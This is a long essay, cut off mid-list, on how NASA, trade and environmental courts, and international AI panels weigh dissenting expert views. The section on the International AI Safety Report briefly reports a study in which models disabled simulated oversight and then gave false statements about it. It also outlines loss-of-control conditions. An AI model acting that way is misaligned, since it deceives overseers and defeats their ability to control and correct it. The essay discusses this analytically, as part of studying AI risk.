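Before each of three flights, specialists argued that part of the vehicle was unsafe, and NASA, the American space agency, flew anyway. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle Discovery returned safely in 2006, and so did the Artemis II capsule in 2026. NASA soon learns whether a crew has come home, whereas nobody will live long enough to check an estimate of the earthquake shaking that a site should experience once in 100,000 years. Even so, a safe return is much weaker evidence against the dissenters than it seems.

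### Challenger and the cold joints

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, made them in segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. Pressure at ignition opened each joint slightly, so the rubber had to spring back fast enough to fill the gap, but cold rubber springs back slowly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, described Thiokol's own tests, in which a ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

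On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah told NASA by telephone that it should not launch with the rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, an engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reasoning.

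During a half-hour break that Thiokol had requested, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to put on his "management hat", and four managers reversed the recommendation. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken for launching, though some said later that they would support the decision. Most of the engineers present therefore probably opposed the launch.

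The engineers could not quantify the danger, which weakened their case. Managers compared the flights with damaged rings but left out those without damage. They saw no pattern between 53°F and 75°F, because hot gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

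C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line comes from looking at the results afterwards. But Thiokol had already linked cold to leaks after the 53°F flight in January 1985, and Challenger flew in far colder weather. The air at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees below the previous coldest launch, according to extracts from the commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

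Lund told the Rogers Commission that NASA had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove the booster would fail. Nobody could prove that, but proof wasn't needed to justify a delay. The chance of failure only had to be high enough to outweigh the harm of waiting, and Thiokol had first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. If losing a shuttle and its crew is a thousand times worse than a short delay, a 0.1% chance of failure is enough to justify the delay. Mulloy was thinking of a longer delay, because a permanent 53°F rule might have prevented a launch until April. That was a fair objection to the rule, but NASA could have postponed one launch and argued about the rule later.

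The officials who gave the final approval heard none of this. Mulloy spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the dispute with Thiokol. William Lucas, Marshall's director, had heard early that evening that Thiokol was worried about the seals, but heard the next morning that the matter was resolved and everyone now agreed. Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center.

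Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and the Rogers Commission traced the accident to a failed joint in the right booster. It called the decision process seriously flawed and found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also thought that NASA would very probably not have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F if he had known. His claim is believable, even though he made it after the accident, because even Hardy had refused to overrule the contractor.

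### The formal dissent process

In February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. During launch, a 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot air during re-entry. NASA later created a standard procedure for technical disagreements. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explains that dissenting views had sometimes failed to reach the right decision-makers.

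An individual can file a formal dissent against a decision that they judge to be against NASA's best interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). The agency had called this a "dissenting opinion" until August 2020. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* and a later NASA presentation describe the main steps:

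1. The dissenter discusses the disagreement with the people responsible and documents it.
2. The two sides prepare a joint memo. If time is short, they can present their views orally instead, with every affected organisation present.
3. They take the dispute to the next level of management and inform managers at least two levels above the original decision.
4. The manager who receives the dissent writes the decision on the memo, returns it to the dissenter and puts it in the project's records.
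5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal, one level at a time, as far as the Administrator, who heads NASA. The manager must support the dissenter's right to do so.

Like Mazur's exchange of claims in New York, the joint memo requires the two sides to identify exactly where they disagree and shows a manager whether each has answered the other.

Three "technical authorities", for engineering, safety and health, guide dissents through the process. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that their authority comes from the Administrator through a separate line from the programme managers'. A manager worried about the schedule therefore can't settle a safety dispute just by outranking the engineer.

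The two-level rule would have addressed the main failure before Challenger's launch. Marshall treated the O-rings as a matter for its own level, and the next two levels up were Aldrich and Moore. But someone has to start the process. Thiokol had just overruled its own engineers, and nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked at the end of the teleconference whether anyone disagreed with launching.

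*Stifling Dissent*, a study by the watchdog group POGO of dissent channels across the US government, found few public cases in which such a channel had changed a policy. Successful dissents may attract less attention, because there is little to report when a manager gives way early. Still, senior officials who are guaranteed to hear an objection may not act on it.

### Discovery's launch in 2006

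Discovery's July 2006 flight, STS-121, was the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. On the first, a one-pound piece of foam had broken off a wind deflector on the fuel tank. NASA removed the deflectors, but engineers still worried about the ice-frost ramps, the foam that covered 37 metal fittings on the tank. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that the largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage.

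Spaceflight Now reported that engineers could not rule out the loss of larger pieces of foam because they could not explain why such pieces had not come off already. They also did not have a better ramp. In a wind tunnel, a large chunk of a redesigned ramp blew off, while the old design lost only a little foam under similar conditions.

NASA's engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", which meant foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage within about 100 flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a risk that NASA formally classed as unacceptable. If "probable" means a 50% chance over 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7% per flight, or about 11% over the 17 flights NASA still planned.

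Spaceflight Now reported that at the review on 17 June, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese crossed out the words of agreement on the flight certificate and wrote that they were "no go". NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) describes further opposition in parts of both the engineering and safety organisations.

Normally their dissent would have led to another review at a higher level. But the Administrator, Mike Griffin, attended this review, heard their arguments and accepted the risk himself. O'Connor and Scolese then added a note to the certificate saying they would not appeal. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they said that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying but the crew could return safely.

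Griffin disagreed with the rating and argued that even catastrophic foam damage would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, where the astronauts could try to repair it or move into the International Space Station. NASA was preparing another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue them. He was willing to risk the vehicle because the government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and he wanted to finish building the station first. He also said he would not want to continue the programme after another major accident.

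The refuge reduced the danger to the crew but did not remove it. According to *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*, officials said the station could support nine people for more than 80 days, though O'Connor called that "a real stress". Atlantis would have launched with the same kind of ramps. If the repair and rescue plans together had a one-in-ten chance of failing, a 0.7% risk to the vehicle meant a 0.07% risk to the crew.

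O'Connor thought that the Administrator had the right to accept such a risk but the shuttle programme did not, and he voted against the launch partly to make sure that the decision reached the Administrator. Anyone who saw only his "no go" would have thought him more opposed to flying than he was. His reasons showed that the remaining dispute was largely over a value judgement about how much risk to the vehicle was worth taking to finish the station.

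Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. Griffin's choice was reasonable given what he knew, because he had heard the objections directly and the dissenters accepted the risk to the crew. The safe landing adds very little support for that judgement, because if the risk was 0.7%, Discovery would have avoided catastrophic damage more than 99 times in 100.

### Artemis II and Orion's heat shield

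Orion is the capsule that NASA built to carry astronauts to the Moon and back. Its heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to wear away gradually as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in late 2022, the charred material came off in larger pieces than expected, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?*. The capsule still landed safely.

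Artemis I had used a "skip" re-entry, in which Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then came down. NASA's ground tests indicated that this path had let gas build up inside the heat shield's Avcoat material until it cracked. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, reviewed the investigation. In December 2024 NASA announced that Artemis II would keep its existing shield but fly a shorter distance between entering the atmosphere and landing, so the shield would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the damage.

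The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a heat-shield engineer and former astronaut who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reports that he accused NASA of "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives. His concern was understandable, because the four crew members would depend on the same kind of shield that had failed to behave as designed. NASA relied on its explanation of the cracks and on ground tests to answer him, since no capsule with this shield had flown the new path. Camarda had left NASA and made his case in public, without the option O'Connor and Scolese had of writing their dissent on the flight certificate.

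Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April. NASA (2026) reported that the first inspections found fewer and smaller areas of lost char than on Artemis I. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said it was too early to draw conclusions, according to WPTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online*.

### How much a safe return proves

Suppose that critics put the chance of losing a crew at 5%, the agency puts it at 0.1%, and an outsider thinks both estimates are equally likely to be right. If the first crew returns safely, the outsider should still give the critics about a 49% chance of being right, because a safe return was 95% likely by their estimate and 99.9% likely by the agency's. It would take 59 safe flights in a row to bring that chance below 5%, but a loss on the first flight would have raised it to 98%. An AI developer that releases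 a model over its testers' objections and sees no harm learns just as little about who was right if the testers warned of an unlikely disaster.

Challenger's last launch followed 24 safe shuttle flights. The chance of such a run would have been about 29% even if each flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster. Only four of those flights had O-rings at 63°F or below, so the record contained little evidence about a launch near freezing.

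The condition of the rings after those flights should have worried managers more than the safe landings reassured them. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches, although they had calculated a maximum of 0.090. Marshall then imposed a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy waived six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe flight became a reason to lower the standards for the next.

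NASA made a similar mistake with foam. Investigators of the Columbia accident identified six earlier flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank, and all six had landed safely. Each flight showed that the shuttle could survive the loss of a particular piece of foam, but also that the tank was shedding foam when it was not supposed to.

The inspection of Artemis II is more informative than its safe return, because NASA had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage. In October 2026 NASA reported nine spots of lost char, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said that the shorter path had reduced cracking and char loss by a factor of ten. This is good evidence that NASA understood the cause well enough to limit the damage, but weaker evidence about the safety margin, since a count of damaged spots doesn't show how much more damage the capsule could have survived. Engineers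 were still taking samples from the shield and comparing laser scans of its surface with preflight measurements.

More flights won't settle the question because the old shield will not fly again, according to WFTV's *Artemis II data analysis underway as NASA eyes next moon mission* (2026). NASA has changed the Avcoat blocks for Artemis III to make their permeability more consistent. If Camarda was right that the old shield carried a risk of several per cent, one crewed flight was unlikely to reveal it.

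## Hormone-treated beef and the law on minority science

A government that bans a product often has to convince a judge, because companies or countries that lose sales can challenge the ban. Mike Griffin did not have to do this before he launched Discovery over the objections of his safety chief and chief engineer. In these challenges, courts have had to say when a government may act on a scientific view that most experts reject, and they have mostly tried to do so without deciding which scientists are right.

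### Europe's ban and the duty to assess risk

In the 1980s the European Communities, now the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1996. The SPS Agreement, a WTO treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, lets each country choose its own level of protection, even one stricter than international standards. But a country must base its health measures on a risk assessment and may not maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence.

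A WTO panel ruled against Europe in 1997. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, upheld the result in January 1998 but rejected much of the panel's reasoning. The panel had seemed to require a risk of some minimum size, and the Appellate Body found no such requirement in the treaty. The Appellate Body did require a "rational relationship" between the measure and a risk assessment, but Europe could rely on an assessment written by someone else and did not have to prove that its officials had considered one when they passed the ban.

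The Appellate Body also held that an assessment could include both mainstream and dissenting views. It said that governments usually follow the mainstream but may act in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent.

Europe still lost, because its evidence did not address the risk it claimed. The assessments that had examined these hormones as growth promoters, including two by an international committee on food additives, found them safe if farmers followed good practice. Europe relied heavily on reports from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. These showed that such hormones could cause cancer, but did not examine the tiny residues left in meat.

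There was almost no evidence on MGA, one of the six hormones. The United States and Canada declined to submit the assessments they knew of, saying the material was confidential, and Europe lost on MGA too. This seems harsh, since the countries defending the hormone were withholding evidence. The treaty lets governments take provisional measures when evidence is insufficient, but Europe had chosen not to rely on that provision.

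Europe also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones. The panel had treated misuse as a policy matter, outside the scope of a risk assessment. The Appellate Body disagreed, saying that an assessment should cover risks "in the real world where people live and work and die". But Europe had not assessed the risk of misuse either.

### Dr Lucier's estimate

Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel, estimated the breast cancer risk from the residues. He said that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases would be related to oestrogens from all sources outside the body, and one would come from eating meat from treated cattle, if farmers used the hormones as prescribed.

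The panel dismissed this as a statistical range of "0 to 1 in a million". The Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not based it on his own studies of residues in meat, not because the risk was small. It held that his single opinion could not outweigh direct studies of residues. That was reasonable because, although Lucier may have been right, a figure given at a meeting without a published derivation is hard to check.

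In a footnote, the Appellate Body calculated that Lucier's estimate could mean up to 371 cancers among the EU's 371 million people. This is too high because his estimate was per million women, and the population includes men. The correct figure is about 190 cases over the women's lifetimes, or two or three a year. No survey could detect so few among the roughly 280,000 breast cancers a year that his other figure implies. Without identifying these cases, scientists could still measure the residues and estimate the danger from doses of that size, which is the kind of specific evidence Europe lacked.

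Even if Lucier was right, the case for the ban depended on a value judgement. If preventing one cancer is worth €5 million, then by his figures the ban was worth about €13 million a year, or 3 to 4 cents per person. A government could reasonably put a higher value on avoiding a risk that consumers had not chosen, and under the treaty that choice was Europe's.

### The 2008 ruling on scientific rigour

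Europe kept the ban, and the United States and Canada imposed trade sanctions in 1999. In 2003 Europe passed a new version of the ban based on further studies and argued that the sanctions should end. In its second major ruling, *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body explained what a panel should check when a government relies on a minority view.

The panel should first identify the science behind the measure and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The conclusion does not need the support of most scientists, but the work must be rigorous enough to count as reputable science in its field. The panel should then check that the government's reasoning is coherent, that the evidence supports its conclusions and that those conclusions justify the measure. The panel should not decide whether the assessment is correct.

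This test assesses a scientist's methods separately from the popularity of the result. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren could have passed it before most specialists accepted their explanation of ulcers, because they had grown the bacterium from patients' stomachs and other laboratories could repeat the work. Mbeki's dissenters would have had more trouble, since several of them had never worked on HIV. The test is less fair to a minority whose method is in dispute, because the field that rejects the method also sets the standard.

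The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding against the new ban, in part because two of the panel's scientific advisers had taken part in the international assessments that Europe was contesting and so were partly judging their own work. But the Appellate Body could not complete the analysis itself, so it never settled whether the new ban was lawful. Europe welcomed the ruling even though its exports still faced sanctions (WTO, 2008). The two sides eased the dispute in 2009 with a deal that let more hormone-free American beef into Europe.

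### Pfizer v Council

Meanwhile, Europe's own courts had considered a ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin that went against the advice of a European scientific committee. Farmers had added the drug to pig and poultry feed for about 30 years to make the animals grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a group of antibiotics that doctors might need for serious infections. Some scientists feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the whole group and pass that resistance to bacteria in people.

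Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in feed, and the European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition whether the ban was justified. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the committee answered on 10 July 1998 that it found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that a full assessment would have to wait for evidence of how much resistance was passing from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of such transfer, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new. In December the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed.

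Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The court ruled in September 2002 that expert advice does not bind the Council. The committee's members had scientific legitimacy but "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". However, an institution that rejects their opinion must give reasons of a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". It may not act on "mere conjecture", though it need not prove that the danger is real.

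Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, shows how the court applied this duty in its 519-paragraph judgment. The court first checked whether the Council had distorted the committee's findings, and then whether the Council's conclusions followed from the evidence. The Council passed both checks because it had used parts of the committee's own analysis and had other studies suggesting a link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in people. The court gave little weight to the committee's reply about the rats because the committee had not followed its own procedures or explained its view, so the duty to give reasons applied to the experts as well.

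Much of the disagreement was about how much evidence justified a ban. The committee wanted to know how much resistance was being transferred, and the Council had to decide whether to wait for that answer. The court accepted that resistance is "virtually irreversible", whereas the Council could lift its ban if later research was reassuring. This difference lowers the amount of evidence needed to justify a ban and was probably the Council's best argument.

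The Council's position was also less unusual than the committee's opinion suggests. A single committee's view is not always the majority view of its field, and according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the World Health Organization and other expert bodies had recommended ending the practice in 1997 and 1998.

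On the same day the court upheld the ban on another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had given no opinion on it. The court accepted that the Council could rely on what scientists already knew about similar antibiotics. This makes the duty look less demanding, since a government that never asks its committee has no opinion to rebut. But the court said that governments must normally ask, and treated this case as an exception.

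A regulator that follows its committee's advice can also lose in court. Later in 2002 the same court, the Court of First Instance, annulled Commission decisions to withdraw several slimming drugs from the market. A medicines committee had recommended the withdrawals, but the court found that the committee had used exactly the same data as in 1996, when it reached a different conclusion, and that its assessment of acceptable risk had not changed. An appeal court upheld the annulment in 2003 on a different ground, that the Commission had lacked the power to withdraw the drugs.

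### American courts and an agency's own experts

American courts usually give agencies more discretion when experts disagree. *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) concerned a dam that the Army Corps of Engineers was building on Elk Creek in Oregon. Federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and to update the study if significant new information appears. Two state biologists had warned that the dam would harm fish, and a soil survey suggested that the water downstream might be muddier than the Corps expected. Environmental groups argued that this new information required the Corps to update its study.

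The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that when specialists conflict, an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. The judge must still check that the agency considered the new information and made a reasoned decision. The Corps had hired two outside experts, who found serious faults in the biologists' work.

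Under this rule the number of experts on each side does not matter, so an agency can follow a minority view if its own experts hold it. But an agency's staff may share its errors and interests. A court applying *Marsh* would probably have upheld the Corps's mistaken advice against the Mississippi jetties, because it came from the Corps's own officers. *Marsh* also gives little help to an agency head who wants to overrule the agency's own experts. General administrative law would still require a reasonable explanation based on the evidence.

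*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) extended this deference to how much an agency must study. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court ruled that the board should have looked more closely at the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling, though three gave narrower reasons.

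The majority told judges to defer substantially to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and detail of an environmental review. It added that a flaw in the review does not automatically invalidate the project's approval. The ruling affects rival scientists, although the case was not about them. Under *Marsh*, an agency has to consider a dissenter's new evidence before rejecting it, but after *Seven County* the agency may sometimes be able to leave the dissenter's subject out of the review, if that subject concerns the effects of separate projects. Both cases interpret the same environmental law, and other American laws can require more.

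### Where the three systems agree and differ

None of the three systems requires a government to follow the majority of scientists. A government can usually act on a minority view if qualified people reached it by examining the specific question, the view supports the government's action, and the government can explain how.

| | World trade law | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical challenge | One country attacks another's restriction | A company attacks an EU ban | An affected group attacks an agency's decision |
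| Support needed for a minority view | Rigorous work on the specific risk | Reasons comparable in weight to the committee's opinion | Reasonable opinion of the agency's own experts |
| Can the government supply its justification later? | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |

These differences could change the outcome of a case. If Lucier had worked for an American agency and set out his estimate in a reasoned report, a court might well have let the agency rely on it. In the EU, the Council would also have had to answer the committees that found the hormones safe.

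Trade law also requires a country to justify restricting a product but not allowing one, so the United States and Canada never had to prove to the WTO that their beef was safe. In *Marsh*, the people challenging the government wanted more caution, and deference worked against them. A deferential court protects the government's choice, whether or not it is the cautious one.

### Good reasons and sound choices

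One objection is that these tests reward governments for writing good explanations more than for choosing well. The legal scholar Joseph Corkin, whom Paskalev quotes, thought *Pfizer* had set the standard of evidence so low that EU institutions could make most of their rules "review-proof". A skilled legal department can probably find respectable studies to support a decision ministers have already made for political reasons.

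Paskalev replies that judges can check whether an argument is valid without deciding whether it is sound. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A judge who can't tell whether resistance passes from pigs to people can still notice that a ministry has misquoted a study or ignored the main objection. Asking judges to decide soundness as well would put them in the position of Goldman's layperson.

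Written reasons can also restrict a government later. Paskalev gives the example of a genetically modified potato with a gene for resistance to two antibiotics. The EU's food safety agency supported the potato partly because it considered those antibiotics unimportant in medicine. The World Health Organization then listed them as very important. The agency kept its conclusion but changed its argument, which damaged its credibility, and five member states challenged the authorisation in court. In 2013 the court annulled the authorisation on procedural grounds, without deciding who was right about the antibiotics. But critics could attack the decision effectively because the agency had stated its reasons.

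This reply works only if judges check the reasoning. In *Gowan* (2010), the EU's highest court upheld a pesticide restriction that the Commission had imposed against expert advice. Paskalev thought the judges examined the Commission's reasons only superficially, and that no later court had matched the rigour of *Pfizer*.

Other critics, including Damian Chalmers and Elizabeth Fisher, worried instead that *Pfizer* demanded too much. Paskalev agrees that the burden of justifying a departure from expert advice encouraged EU institutions to defer to their experts. A Commission that wanted to reject its AI experts' advice would probably face the same burden. This burden is useful when the experts are right, but it also discourages a government from acting on a well-founded minority warning, especially if the committee has far more scientists to write its opinion than the government has to answer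 it.

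## How international AI panels record disagreement

A government can often defend a policy based on a minority scientific view if it can explain the evidence, but first it has to learn what the minority thinks. Three international bodies now advise governments on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time): a 40-member United Nations scientific panel, the team behind the *International AI Safety Report*, and a 60-member European Union scientific panel. None of their founding rules requires a count of how many experts took each side, and only the *International AI Safety Report* began with a rule that let dissenters have their views printed.

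### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel, calls for one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. No more than two members can share a nationality or affiliation, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The resolution has no rules on voting, what counts as agreement, or what a member who disagrees can do.

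Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments passed a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore had to write the rules.

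The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has much more detailed procedures. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how IPCC authors try to reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. If they can't, they express their uncertainty on a standard scale, and may set out competing interpretations and attach dissenting comments. But the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, while the UN's AI panel has to report every year.

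At least one proposal to the UN, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested recording dissenting opinions in notes. It also suggested that an Advisory Council approve the final report and amend its wording, by a two-thirds majority if necessary, to encourage political support. Dissenting notes would have been especially useful under that arrangement because they could show readers where the scientists disagreed with the council's changes.

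The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". Its disclaimer says the content represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, and a fuller one is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

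The disclaimer gives a government very little information about where the panel disagrees. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and each of the 40 members rejects five, for 200 objections in all. If the objections are spread evenly, only two members reject each claim. If they all fall on the same ten claims, an average of 20 members reject each of those ten. The same disclaimer could describe either report, so a minister relying on one of the ten disputed claims would not know that about half the panel rejected it.

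A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the panel for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They asked it to publish how it makes decisions when members disagree, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. They slightly overstated the disclaimer by quoting it as a statement that no member endorses every point. The actual wording would also fit a panel whose members agreed on everything. That ambiguity supports their main complaint, because readers can't tell whether there was any disagreement to smooth over.

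On jobs, for example, the report contrasts a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the *International AI Safety Report* cites national studies from both countries that found no effect on overall employment, alongside other studies that found declines among young workers. So the contrast may partly be between young workers and the whole workforce. An economist on the panel could reasonably have objected to the interpretation, but the panel's report doesn't show whether anyone did.

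The United Nations' *FAQ* had already answered a related criticism, that governments might filter the AI panel's findings, by stating that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel's arrangement prevents governments from removing a minority view, but the panel's own majority could still remove it.

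### Members' and funders' interests

The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members to keep disclosing them afterwards, but it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the report. The report named the panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture, meaning control of the panel by the interests it assesses.

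Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology companies. Excluding them would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but the panel would also lose some knowledge of frontier systems, since developers keep much of their testing data private.

In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a reason to examine the panel's conclusions more closely, but they don't show that any conclusion is wrong.

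These interests may push in different directions. An employee of an AI company might play down a danger, while a researcher whose funding depends on studying catastrophes might exaggerate it. Tucker and colleagues suspected the second kind of bias, noting that the report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research of some prominent members. They did not question those members' integrity, but said readers could not tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the choice of members. Signed dissents would help by showing whether industry members had taken one side and everyone else the other.

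### The chair's report

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the report and had "ultimate responsibility" for it. More than 30 writers drafted the text. An Expert Advisory Panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. Neither group voted on the findings. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the chair's views.

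This arrangement settles disputes faster than negotiation among 40 people and makes one person answerable for the result, but the chair's judgement can affect every disputed sentence. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures for the first report, said that the chair would decide if the advisory panel could not agree, but that members who still disagreed could have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. Only the advisory panel had this right, so it did not cover a writer whom the chair overruled.

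Those procedures applied to the first report and were due for review before any later report. The 2026 edition's contents page lists no appendix of differing views. The advisers may all have been satisfied, or some may have chosen not to object in public, perhaps because their governments had nominated them. The procedures may also have changed.

The 2026 report does describe disagreement among experts in general, for example in its section on loss of control. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The report states that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

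They then explain that the dispute depends on three conditions for a severe loss of control: systems must be capable of undermining human control, tend to do so, and be deployed where they have the opportunity. The writers judged from evidence published before December 2025 that the systems of the time were not capable enough. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. But in one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

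Separating the three conditions is useful because experts can agree on the total risk and still disagree about its causes. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance that systems will become capable enough, a 10% chance that capable systems will have the tendency, and a 50% chance that they will then get the opportunity. Another puts the first two figures at 10% and 90% and agrees on the third. Both therefore put the total risk at 4.5%. Evidence that AI had become far more capable would greatly raise the second expert's estimate but hardly change the first's. If restricting what AI systems may access halved the chance of opportunity, it would halve the risk by either estimate, so a government could justify that precaution without deciding who was right.

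The section gives no such probabilities and no headcount. It cites six works for the view that extinction-level outcomes are plausible and four for the view that they are not. These counts don't show how experts are split, because they depend on which works were chosen, and one camp may publish more on the subject. A government reading the section learns both sides' arguments but not which side is in the minority.

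The UN panel's section on AI agents is less informative about this dispute. It states that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, but does not mention experts who consider such scenarios implausible. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

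### How the EU panel adopts a warning

A scientific panel helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members can't work for AI providers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public.

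The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. It can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

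1. Members can decide to prepare an alert on their own initiative.
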